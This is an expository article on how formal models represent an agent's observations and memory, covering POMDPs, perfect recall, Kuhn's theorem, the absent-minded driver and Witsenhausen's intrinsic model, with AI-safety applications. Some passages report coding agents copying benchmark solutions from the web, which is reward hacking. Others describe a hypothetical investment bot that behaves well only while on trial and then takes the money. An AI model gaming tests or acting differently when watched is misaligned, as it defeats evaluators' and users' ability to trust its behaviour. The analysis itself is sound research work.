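# Representing what an AI can observe and condition on in formal models of its environment

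## Strategies, observations and memory: the basic concepts

A formal model of decision making describes an agent, which may be a person, an organisation or a computer program, and its environment, which is everything outside the agent that affects the result. Game theory, control theory and artificial intelligence all use such models. Each model includes an information structure, which specifies who knows what at each decision, including what they know of earlier actions. The information structure determines which courses of action count as possible, so a mistake in it carries over into conclusions about what the agent could achieve and what it has an incentive to do. Researchers in AI safety use these models to ask whether a system would let people switch it off, whether a human overseer could catch its errors, and whether its behaviour in a test is a guide to its behaviour afterwards, and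 changing only the information structure can change the answers.

A state describes everything the model represents about the situation at one moment. An action is something the agent can do, and an observation is the information the agent receives before it acts, which often covers only part of the state. A strategy, often called a "policy", is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every piece of information the agent may have. To compare strategies, the modeller assigns each outcome a number, called its utility. A strategy's expected utility is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome under that strategy. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if to maximise expected utility. Their theorem is the usual justification for ranking strategies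 this way.

A strategy is a function that selects an agent's actions, and the main difficulty is deciding what its inputs should be. If two states look the same to the agent, it cannot follow a rule that picks a different action in each, because it would have to tell them apart to apply the rule. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2014) formalizes this condition as if O(s) = O(t), then α(s) = α(t), where O(s) is what the agent observes in state s and α(s) is what it does there. Strategies that meet the condition are called "uniform". Game theorists have required the same thing since Harold Kuhn's work of 1953. As Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) recount in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, Kuhn's definition requires a player's strategy to be constant on every information set, a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart. In the lecture slides *Game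 Theory 2024*, Ulle Endriss describes a game with hidden information as a game in which everyone sees everything, but some of the strategies are forbidden. This description is useful for checking a model, since one can ask whether the real system could carry out each of the remaining strategies. A strategy is implementable if it uses only what the decision maker can observe, remember and compute when it acts.

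### Guessing a coin

Someone tosses a fair coin. The agent says "heads" or "tails" and earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

If the agent sees the coin first, a deterministic strategy specifies an answer for each of two observations, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 strategies: always say heads, always say tails, name the face that shows, and name the opposite face. Their expected utilities are 1/2, 1/2, 1 and 0, so the agent can achieve 1. If the agent does not see the coin, it must give the same answer in both states, which leaves only "always say heads" and "always say tails", each with expected utility 1/2. Randomising does not help, because an agent that says heads with probability q is right with probability q/2 + (1 − q)/2, which is 1/2 for every q.

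A modeller who includes the observation when the real agent lacks it will therefore report a value of 1 when the true value is 1/2. The model has the right payoffs, probabilities and actions, and its only error is to include two extra strategies, one of which always wins. The error is larger with a fair die and six possible answers. An agent that sees the die has 6⁶ = 46,656 deterministic strategies, while an agent that does not has 6, and wrongly including the observation multiplies the value by six. The number of strategies does not determine the value, though. An agent whose glimpse of the coin is correct 80% of the time has the same four strategies as an agent that sees it perfectly, but its best strategy earns only 0.8.

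A model that represents observation correctly can still misrepresent the agent's other limits, such as memory. If the agent sees the coin in the morning but answers in the evening with no record of what it saw, it is back to two strategies and an expectation of 1/2. An agent can also forget what it did. If it is rewarded for saying heads once and tails once over two rounds, it needs to know in the second round what it said in the first. Heymann and colleagues therefore state memory of past information and memory of past actions as separate conditions. Perfect recall, the property that a player never forgets what it knew or did, requires both.

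How well an agent can do can depend on what other decision makers know, even when the agent's own observations and strategies stay the same. Suppose that, instead of the coin being tossed, a person who wants the agent to be wrong places it. If the person places the coin without hearing the agent's answer, the agent can say heads or tails with equal probability and will be right half the time, however the person places the coin. If the person hears the answer first, the agent is never right.

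What decision makers know about each other's actions can determine the order in which they move. Heymann and colleagues give an example with two decision makers, Alice and Bob, in which Alice knows Bob's action but Bob does not know hers. Bob must move first, since Alice cannot know an action he has not yet taken. But the order of moves does not by itself determine who knows what, because Alice could move second and still not know what Bob did.

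Finally, an agent may have the information but be unable to use it. Suppose the agent is shown, instead of the coin, a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The primes are chosen so that the smaller one ends in 1 or 3 if the coin fell heads and in 7 or 9 if it fell tails. The number fully determines the correct answer, so a function from such numbers to correct answers exists, and it passes the test of uniformity. But a real agent could not implement that function as a strategy, because no publicly known method would factor such a number in a reasonable time on existing computers.

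### Decisions in sequence

The standard model for a series of decisions is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by four components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′), which is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a), which is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s. What happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, and modellers often give later rewards less weight. An MDP agent may be quite unsure what its actions will lead to, but it always knows which state it is in, so its strategy can simply map states to actions.

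A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) removes that certainty. It adds a set of observations and an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent receives only the observation, never the state. Its strategy may use the whole history of its observations and actions, but the agent loses nothing by compressing that history into a belief state, a list of probabilities for the possible states. It updates this list after each step by the rules of probability.

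Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor of four squares in a row. The third is the goal and the other three look alike. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, and the agent stays where it is if it hits a wall. It starts on one of the three ordinary squares, each equally likely. After one move east that does not reach the goal, its probabilities for squares 1, 2 and 4 are 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent now has good reason to go west, because it is probably on square 4, even though its current observation is the same as at the start.

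An agent without memory cannot reason like this, and the cost is easy to work out from the same probabilities. Suppose that the agent stops when it reaches the goal, and count the moves it needs on average:

| What the agent can act on | Strategy | Expected moves |
|---|---|---|
| Its exact square, as in an MDP | East on squares 1 and 2, west on square 4 | 1.56 |
| Whether it has already made a move | West once, then always east | 2.78 |
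| No memory, but random choice | East with probability 3/4 at every move | 2.95 |
| No memory and no random choice | Always east | 4.53 |

A modeller who treats the corridor as an MDP would expect the agent to take 1.56 moves, but an agent with neither memory nor randomness can do no better than 4.53. The entire difference comes from square 4, where an agent that always heads east pushes against the wall until it slips backwards into the goal, which takes ten moves on average. Remembering only whether it has moved yet removes more than half of the difference. Randomising removes nearly as much, because the agent then sometimes takes the right action on each of the squares it cannot tell apart. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), a survey of such models, treats this as a general trade-off between randomness and memory. Randomness did not help in the coin game, so whether it can make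 up for missing information depends on the problem.

### Two opposite errors

A model can contain surplus strategies, which the real system could not follow, and it can have missing strategies, which the real system could follow but the modeller left out. For one agent in a fixed environment, adding strategies never makes the best available strategy worse. Surplus strategies can therefore only make the agent look more capable than it is, and missing strategies can only make it look less capable.

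With a second player, the direction of the error can reverse, because surplus strategies given to the opponent can make the first player too cautious. Programs for card games such as bridge and skat have long used a shortcut. They guess the hidden cards, solve the game as though everyone could see them, repeat this with many guesses and average the results. Each solution may be right for its own deal, but the player does not know which deal is the real one. The average therefore assumes that the player can act differently in positions the player cannot tell apart, an error that researchers call strategy fusion. In an example from *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (2024), the first player may leave the game for a payoff of −0.6 or play a round of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent does not see the first player's choice. The opponent can do no better than to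 pick each option with equal probability, so playing is worth 0 and the first player should play. But the shortcut lets the opponent answer each choice with the one that beats it, so playing looks like a certain loss of 1 and the program leaves.

Some models deliberately include surplus strategies. AIXI, an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter defined mathematically, chooses each action as a function of all its past actions, observations and rewards, weighing every computable environment. No computer could carry out this calculation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) objects that AIXI defines rational action only for an agent much bigger than the world it has to learn about, whereas a real agent is part of its world and smaller than it. The paper does not object to the impracticality itself, since an ideal that nobody can run may still help explain agents that people can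 build. The right test for any idealisation of memory or computing power seems to be whether the conclusion would still hold for an agent without the idealised capacity.

Missing strategies are harder to notice, because the modeller has not thought of them. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an evolutionary search that wired ten transistors into physical circuits, rather than simulated ones, to produce a 25-kilohertz oscillator without capacitors. Some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced this result, because the experimenter decides beforehand which parts of a simulated environment can affect the agent. Anyone who lists the observations for a formal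 model makes the same kind of decision.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale in tests of AI coding agents. These tests often use software tasks that human programmers have already completed in public. Reading the score as skill at solving the task assumes that the agent sees the task but not the published solution. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied reference solutions from the web on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of these successes remained when the model had no access to the site. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) gives scores from Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. When Cursor blocked access to the known solutions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. A vendor's measurements deserve some caution, though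 these reflect poorly on Cursor's own model.

An overlooked memory can have the same effect as an overlooked observation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that, in a cricket betting exercise, an AI agent's bets won 61.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a well-calibrated market. This is consistent with the model having seen the results in its training data, but the gap is modest and might also come from skill, so this is only a suspicion. A modeller who assumes that the agent knows only what the exercise shows it would rule out this explanation.

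One can remove such a mismatch by either correcting the model or changing the system to match it. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI changes the system by cutting off network access and deleting the later history of the code before the agent begins. Which approach is better depends on the purpose of the test. Jain points out that some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses whatever it can find, so open access belongs in those tasks.

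A modeller can also make either error about the human in the model. The coin can stand for a fault in an AI system, present with probability 1/2, and the guess for an overseer's decision to stop the system or leave it running. An overseer who sees whether the fault is present always decides correctly, while one who sees nothing is right half the time. If a modeller assumes the first kind of overseer in a safety argument when the actual overseer sees nothing, the argument overstates the value of oversight by a factor of two. A modeller can also underestimate the overseer, by assuming that this person sees only the system's own report when they can also inspect the logs.

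A model can likewise give the environment too much or too little information about the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, and an interviewer who is either a superb judge of character or able to read the applicant's source code. If the model leaves out the interviewer's insight, stealing from the employer is just another action whose gains and risks the applicant can weigh after being hired, but if the model includes it, a firm intention to steal can keep the applicant from being hired and getting the chance to steal.

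## Perfect recall in game trees, and agents that forget

Most formal work on what a player knows at each decision uses the game tree, in the form Harold Kuhn gave it in 1953. The tree starts at a single node, the root. Each branch is an action, and at each branching node either a player picks one or chance does, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final node, which lists the payoffs. Only one path leads from the root to any given node, so each node represents a complete history of the game so far.

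The modeller then sorts each player's nodes into information sets, and the player's strategy must treat all the nodes in a set alike. These nodes must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could tell them apart by the available actions.

Perfect recall is a condition on a player's information sets. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) defines a player's experience at a node h, written exp(h), as the sequence of information sets the player has met and actions it has taken on the way to h, ending with the set that contains h. The player has perfect recall if exp(h) = exp(h′) whenever h and h′ are in the same information set. A player who remembered everything could tell apart two nodes with different experiences, so those nodes would not belong in the same set. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites a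 proof by Ritzberger that perfect recall requires players to remember past information and past actions, and also to tell past, present and future apart.

A tree records what a player knows only at the points where that player acts. Suppose the agent that sees the coin in the morning, but has no record of it in the evening, has nothing to decide in the morning. Then no information set represents what it saw, and the tree is the same as for an agent that never saw the coin. Formally, this agent has perfect recall. If the modeller adds a trivial morning decision, such as which chair to sit in, the same agent has imperfect recall, although it can do no better or worse than before. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, point out that dummy nodes of this kind can turn any game with hidden information into an equivalent one in which forgetting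 is the only limitation. Whether a model has perfect recall therefore depends partly on which decisions the modeller includes.

### Kuhn's theorem

Suppose a player must choose left or right twice. It could toss one coin at the start and, depending on the result, go left both times or right both times. This is a mixed strategy, in which one random draw at the start selects a complete deterministic strategy. The player could instead toss a new coin for each choice. This is a behavioural strategy, in which the player makes an independent random draw at each decision.

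Kuhn proved that a player with perfect recall can do equally well with mixed or behavioural strategies. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that reaches each node of the tree with the same probability, whatever the other players do, and vice versa.

The proof builds the behavioural strategy from the mixed one. At an information set I, let the player choose action a with probability

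b(a | I) = P(the drawn strategy picks a at I, given that it picks all the player's earlier actions on the way to I).

Perfect recall guarantees that this is a single number, because the player's earlier actions are the same for every node in I. Now consider a path on which the player takes actions a₁, a₂ and a₃. The behavioural strategy takes all three with probability

P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁) × P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) = P(a₁, a₂, a₃),

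which is the probability that the original draw selected a strategy containing all three. Chance and the other players contribute the same factors in both cases, so every node keeps its probability. If the earlier actions have probability zero, the player never reaches I and any choice there will do.

For the player who goes left twice or right twice, the construction gives a fair coin toss at the first choice. At the second, the player always repeats its first choice, which it remembers, so the two choices match without a shared coin toss.

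Kuhn's theorem makes it possible to describe a player's randomised play with far fewer numbers. A player with ten information sets and two actions at each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic strategies, so describing a mixed strategy can take 1,023 probabilities, while a behavioural strategy takes ten. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, and Sakos (2025) explains in *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* that Kuhn's theorem extends this result to behavioural strategies when players have perfect recall. Heymann and colleagues use Witsenhausen's intrinsic model to prove a version of Kuhn's theorem that doesn't need a tree.

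### Forgetting a move

The theorem fails when players forget, and how it fails depends on the kind of forgetting. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes forgetfulness, in which a player loses an earlier observation or the outcome of an earlier choice, from absent-mindedness, in which a player cannot tell whether it has already faced the same decision. In a tree, absent-mindedness means that one information set contains two nodes on the same path.

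Their example of forgetfulness is a version of matching pennies, in which Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Say that Bob wins 1 from Alice if the coins differ and loses 1 if they match. Bob must submit his move in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, by which time he has forgotten what he submitted. If he confirms a different move from the one he submitted, he forfeits and loses 1 whatever Alice does.

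Let Bob submit heads with probability p and, independently, confirm heads with probability q. If Alice plays tails, Bob wins only if he chose heads twice, which has probability pq. If she plays heads, he wins only if he chose tails twice, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The product of these probabilities is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, so at least one is no more than 1/4. Bob therefore cannot guarantee winning more than a quarter of the time, and his guaranteed average is at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2. He achieves this by tossing a fair coin on each occasion.

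If Bob instead tosses one coin at the start and uses the result both times, he never contradicts himself. He wins half the time whatever Alice does, for an average of 0. No behavioural strategy reproduces this. Kuhn's construction would require Bob to confirm heads with probability 1 after submitting heads and with probability 0 after submitting tails, but those two nodes are in the same information set, so he must confirm heads with the same probability at both.

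Bob can follow the one-toss strategy only if he still remembers the result of the toss on game day. This memory restores the information he had lost, since the toss reveals what he submitted. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) leaves mixed strategies out of its analysis for this reason. Fox and colleagues draw the extra memory as a variable that the player sets at the start and observes at every later decision. *Behavior strategies, mixed strategies and perfect recall* (1995) makes the more general point that, without perfect recall, both behavior and mixed strategies carry information that the information sets do not describe. A modeller who draws Bob's information sets correctly can therefore still overstate what he can do by listing his four deterministic strategies in a table and solving it in the usual way.

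With independent draws, this game has no equilibrium. Whatever probabilities Alice uses, one of her two moves has probability at least 1/2, and Bob can beat it by choosing the opposite face both times, so he would get at least 0 in any equilibrium. But Alice can respond to any behavioural strategy of Bob's in a way that leaves him with at most −1/2, so he cannot get 0 or more in equilibrium. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves that, for two players with opposed interests, an equilibrium exists exactly when the most a player can guarantee itself equals the least to which its opponent can hold it. For Bob these are −1/2 and 0. When the two values differ, the result depends on who has to commit to a strategy first, and an analyst who looks for an equilibrium to predict behaviour will find none. Forgetting does not always cause this problem. In influence diagrams, sufficient recall, a weaker condition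 than perfect recall, is enough to guarantee an equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate absent-mindedness with a driver planning a trip home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with payoff 0, and the second leads home, with payoff 4. A driver who passes both ends up at a motel, with payoff 1. The exits look alike, and the driver will not remember having passed one.

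A driver with perfect recall continues at the first exit, leaves at the second and gets 4. The absent-minded driver has only two deterministic strategies, because both exits are in the same information set: always exit, which yields 0, and always continue, which yields 1. A mixed strategy chooses between these two at the start, so its average cannot exceed 1 and the driver never gets home. But suppose the driver makes a fresh random choice at each exit, continuing with probability p. The expected payoff is

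0 × (1 − p) + 4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The driver then gets home on two trips out of nine.

Bob and the driver need opposite kinds of randomness:

| What the player can use | Bob's best guaranteed average | Driver's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect recall | 0 | 4 |
| A deterministic strategy, without recall | −1 | 1 |
| One random draw, remembered throughout | 0 | 1 |
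| Independent random draws | −1/2 | 4/3 |

According to a result that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to John Isbell (1957), a single decision maker who is not absent-minded never needs independent draws, because some deterministic strategy does at least as well. Such a player reaches each information set at most once on any path, so the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen there, and moving all the probability to the best action cannot reduce it. The driver can reach the same information set twice, so the formula contains p² and the best p can lie between 0 and 1. For the same reason, random moves helped the agent without memory in Kaelbling and colleagues' corridor, where it faced the same observation repeatedly, but did not help an agent guessing an unseen coin once.

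### Whether to change the plan at an exit

The driver example became famous because it raises a further question, whether the driver should still want to follow the plan on reaching an exit. Without randomization, the best plan is to continue at every exit, which yields 1. A driver who follows this plan and reaches an exit considers it equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving the highway now would yield 0 or 4, an average of 2, which is better than continuing. Yet the driver still wants the same things as before and has learned nothing new, having known all along that an exit would come up.

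Allowing random choices does not remove the conflict. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 of all arrivals are at the first exit. Piccione and Rubinstein take this frequency as the driver's belief on arrival. Suppose the driver now considers a new probability p of continuing, to use at this exit and at any later one. From the first exit this yields 4p − 3p² on average, and from the second 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p. The overall expectation is

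3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = 1/3. There it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. So the driver apparently gains by exiting twice as often. But a driver who used p = 1/3 on every trip would average 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is worse than the original 4/3. The only strategy that survives this kind of review is to continue with probability 4/9, and it earns just 32/27, or about 1.19.

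Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox. They say the driver at an exit decides only what to do there, and should treat the behaviour at the other exit as fixed. If the driver will continue with probability 2/3 at the other exit, leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing now is worth 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that every optimal strategy passes this test, but they regarded it as one reasonable assumption among others.

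Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, proposes forbidding information sets that contain two nodes on one path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may be the one at the first exit. This works as long as both agents behave alike. But Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, point out that the new game has a second equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, more than the original driver can achieve, so the replacement adds a strategy the driver does not have. They also ask why a driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same circumstances may recur further along the road.

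Later work has clarified much of the disagreement by separating two questions: what the driver should believe on arrival, and what a choice at one exit implies about the other. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) describes two combinations of answers that both support the original plan. The first combines causal decision theory, in which a choice at one exit does not affect what happens at the other, with beliefs based on the frequency of arrivals. This gives the calculation of Aumann, Hart and Perry. The second combines evidential decision theory, in which a choice at one exit is evidence that the driver makes the same choice at the other, with beliefs that count each trip once, however many exits it reaches. Since every trip reaches at least one exit, the driver then maximizes the same formula as in the bar, 4p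 − 3p², and again chooses 2/3.

The problem comes from combining frequency beliefs with control over later exits. A trip that goes past the first exit includes two arrivals at an exit. A driver who treats the choice at the second exit as under their control at both arrivals counts that choice twice, which makes leaving the highway look too attractive.

This seems to me to be more than a matter of taste, although Piccione and Rubinstein resisted naming one correct analysis.

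The mismatched combination leads to a strategy that earns less by the driver's own standard. The dispute matters for a program that recalculates its choice at each step, but not for one whose designer fixes its strategy in advance, since 2/3 is the best plan on any account. A program that recalculated using the mismatched combination would settle on 4/9 and lose a ninth of the achievable payoff.

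A strategy can be suboptimal even when no change at a single decision would improve it. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes a player who chooses left or right twice, forgets the first choice, and does well only if the two choices match. Going right twice gives a payoff of 2, and going left twice gives 1. A player who always goes left has no reason to change at either decision, because changing only one would make the choices differ. This would still be true if the payoff for going right twice were a million.

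There are also kinds of forgetting that information sets cannot express. A driver might recognise the first exit but, at the second, be unsure which exit it is. If this driver reasoned perfectly, he could infer from being unsure that he was at the second exit. Information sets build in that inference because they divide the nodes into groups that do not overlap. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops the requirement that the groups not overlap, and finds cases in which the best plan no longer passes the test at the exit, and in which an agent with more information does worse.

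### What recall is worth

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's expected payoff with perfect recall divided by its expected payoff without it. To give a player recall, they split its information sets just enough to separate nodes that it reaches through different experiences. The player then remembers what it once knew and did, but learns nothing else. In one of their examples, a player can average 2/3 without recall, 3/2 with recall and 2 with full information. The value of recall is therefore 9/4, but a modeller who mistakenly gave the player full information would calculate it as 3. For the absent-minded driver, the value of recall is 4 ÷ (4/3) = 3.

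Forgetting one's own moves need not lower a single decision maker's payoff. If there are no chance events and no absent-mindedness, the value of recall is exactly 1, because a player who follows a known deterministic plan can work out which moves it has made. Forgetting hurts Bob only because he plays against Alice. He has to randomize to be unpredictable to her, and he cannot work out from his plan which random move he made.

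Forgetting an observation can lower a player's payoff much more. Suppose chance picks one of n options and the player must name it twice, seeing it before the first answer but forgetting it before the second. The player always succeeds with recall, but only with probability 1/n without it. Berker and colleagues prove that, without absent-mindedness, the number of possible chance outcomes limits the loss from forgetting, and this example reaches that limit.

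Absent-mindedness can reduce a player's payoff even more. Suppose a player must choose left for the first half of n rounds and right for the second half, but loses its memory after every round. With recall it would always succeed, but without recall its best strategy is to toss a fair coin each round, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, or less than one in a million for 20 rounds. In general, a player without recall can try to follow a desired path by choosing each action independently, with probability equal to that action's share of the path. The chance of producing the path this way limits how much recall can help. The driver's way home takes one "continue" and one "exit", so the best chance is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and recall can multiply the driver's payoff by at most 4. The actual factor is 3, because a driver who chooses at random also receives the motel's payoff on some trips.

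Recall can be harmful when other players are involved. Berker and colleagues imagine that Alice is considering an investment bot that offers a free trial before it handles her money. If the bot cannot tell whether the trial is over, it cooperates throughout because cheating might expose it during the trial, and both sides profit. If the bot has perfect recall, it can behave well in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and declines, so both are worse off. A single decision maker with an optimal strategy never loses from recall, since it can ignore what it remembers, but the bot cannot convince Alice that it will.

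### Calculating the best strategy

Forgetting also makes good strategies harder to find. For one decision maker with perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the tree. Without perfect recall the problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also solve many other problems that have no known fast algorithm. Tewolde and colleagues explain the difficulty through the formula for a strategy's expected payoff, which is a polynomial in the strategy's probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Any polynomial can arise this way from some game with forgetting. Polynomials can have many separate peaks, and finding the highest is hard in general. The problem is NP-hard even without absent-mindedness, in trees only three steps deep.

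A fast algorithm exists for one-player games with A-loss recall, a milder kind of forgetting in which the player forgets only which action it took at some earlier point and keeps everything it learned from chance. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) show that any game without absent-mindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, although it may be exponentially larger. They also identify a class of games in which reordering the player's actions is enough, so the game does not grow. With two players, the problem is NP-hard even if one has A-loss recall and the other has perfect recall. Deciding whether an equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists is harder still. *Imperfect-Recall Games* places even an approximate version of that question in a class that computer scientists believe to be harder than NP.

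Exact answers are often too hard to compute, so practical methods look for a strategy that no small adjustment of the probabilities would improve, to a first approximation. These strategies are exactly the ones that pass the causal test at every decision. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first set of benchmarks for such problems, with 61 examples. Some involve an agent in simulated tests, some are random trees, and others concern privacy. One of the privacy problems resembles the game Battleship, except that the agent remembers its hits and forgets its misses, so it may fire at the same empty square again.

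They compared several methods on these problems. Gurobi, a commercial program that searches for the best possible strategy, finished only 27.9% of them. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest, converged on 72.1%. Regret matching, a technique from poker programs, gave the best results overall. It keeps a running total of how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, and chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. One variant converged on 90.2% of the problems and matched the best payoff found by any method on 70.5%, compared with 44.3% for gradient descent. On a tree with about four million nodes, this variant took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. A more elaborate gradient method, AMSGrad, converged on 98.4%, but the researchers tried 27 settings for each problem, whereas regret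 matching has no settings to tune.

These methods can still miss the best strategy. On one random tree with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had found a payoff of 0.69 when its time ran out, while regret matching stopped at 0.65. On a specially constructed problem, all the fast methods end up arbitrarily far below the best payoff. A low score from such a method is therefore weak evidence that a forgetful agent cannot do better.

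### AI systems that forget

An AI system may not have perfect recall, even though a computer can store far more than a person can remember. Designers often have reasons to limit what a system retains, and many systems consist of parts that do not share information. The kind of forgetting that results depends on whether the system can still identify which decision it is facing.

Forgetfulness describes a system that loses data but knows what stage it has reached. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) give the example of a driving assistant that takes over when a human driver makes a serious error. It has to judge how good the driver is, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about that person. A program spread over many machines can also be forgetful, because it may act on one machine without the information it had on another. A language model is in Bob's position if it drafts a document,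 has its memory cleared, and is then told to review the draft's conclusions without seeing them. It knows that it is at the second stage but not what it did at the first.

Absent-mindedness can model a system whose memory is reset to an identical starting point, with the same instructions and no information about how often it has run before, such as an AI that cannot recall earlier tests. It can also model copies of a program that receive identical inputs, even if they run at the same time, because the tree places their decisions one after another on the same path. Tewolde and colleagues (2023) describe a recommendation system that runs on many phones and cannot contact its developers for a day. If every copy follows the same deterministic strategy, all users see the same content and the developers learn little. Independent random choices on each phone produce the variety the developers need.

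A model of copies without shared memory also has to specify whether they share randomness. Programs usually generate random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and copies with the same seed and the same inputs draw the same numbers. In the recommendation system, a common seed would defeat the purpose of randomizing, because every phone would again show the same content. But a common seed would help two copies that had to submit and confirm Bob's move, raising their guaranteed average from −1/2 to 0.

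Small details of the input can change the kind of forgetting or remove it. If the absent-minded driver's dashboard displayed the distance travelled, the two exits would be in separate information sets, and the driver could earn 4 by following a fixed rule for each exit, without remembering anything. A time stamp or step number can do the same for a program that restarts after every task. A system can also lose its data but keep the conclusion it drew from them. Piccione and Rubinstein compare this to an officer in the field who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still send the order to fire. A model that treats every deletion of data as a complete loss of information would leave out the strategies that such a message makes possible.

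Sometimes a model has imperfect recall even though the agent it represents could remember everything. Poker has far too many positions for a program to analyse individually, so programmers have it solve a simplified game in which the player forgets unimportant parts of the past. This leaves room to represent the present in more detail. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games*, this technique was a key component of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em. The program could still remember every card and bet during actual play, so the information sets of the simplified game do not describe what it can observe.

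One party can also promise another that it will forget. Schlegel and Sun consider a buyer who wants to inspect information before paying for it, and a seller who fears the buyer will then have no reason to pay. An AI agent could inspect the information for the buyer and erase it if they do not reach a deal. The seller has to trust the erasure, so Schlegel and Sun suggest running the agent inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that lets outsiders verify which program is running. They acknowledge that attackers have extracted secrets from such environments by measuring timing and memory use. If the buyer can recover the information this way or has kept a hidden copy, the model's information sets are too coarse, and the seller will underestimate what the buyer can do after refusing to pay.

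## Witsenhausen's intrinsic model: information without a fixed order of moves

To build a game tree, the modeller first sets the order of moves and then groups the nodes into information sets. This is awkward when nobody can say in advance who will act first. An AI agent might ask permission before some actions and report others afterwards, or several programs might run in parallel and react to one another's messages. In 1971 the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen published what he called the intrinsic model, in which the modeller first specifies what each decision maker can tell apart and then checks whether any order of moves fits.

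Teneketzis, in *On Information Structures and Nonsequential Stochastic Control*, gives data networks, distributed databases and flexible factories as examples of systems without a fixed order of actions. Which of two actions depends on the other can change with the circumstances. Such systems can outperform systems with a fixed order, but they can also deadlock, with two components each waiting for the other.

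### Building the model

Suppose an AI assistant has prepared a change to a company's database and a human approver reviews it. Each chooses "go" or "stop", and the change takes effect only if both choose "go". The change may contain a fault.

The model has a set of agents, a set Ω of states of nature, and a set of actions Uᵢ for each agent i. Each agent acts exactly once, so a program that makes three decisions counts as three agents. The agents here are the assistant and the approver. A state of nature determines the outcome of every chance event, including those late in the process, so the model needs only one random draw. The states here are "fault" and "no fault".

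The configuration space H contains every combination of a state of nature and one action per agent:

H = Ω × U₁ × … × Uₙ.

A configuration lists everything that happened, but not the order in which it happened. The example has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 configurations.

The last ingredient is an information field for each agent. An event is a set of configurations, such as the four in which the assistant chooses "go". An agent's information field is the collection of events it can recognise before it acts. The field must contain the complement of each of its events, because an agent that can recognise an event can also recognise that it has not occurred. It must also contain the union of any sequence of its events, because an agent that can recognise each of them can recognise that at least one has occurred.

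Leaving the fault aside for now, the configurations form a grid:

| | Approver: go | Approver: stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant: go** | Change takes effect | No change |
| **Assistant: stop** | No change | No change |

If the approver sees the assistant's choice, it can tell the top row from the bottom row but can't distinguish the two cells within a row. The field then contains four events: the top row, the bottom row, the whole grid and the empty set. The two rows are its atoms, which are its smallest nonempty events. If the approver sees nothing, the whole grid is the only atom.

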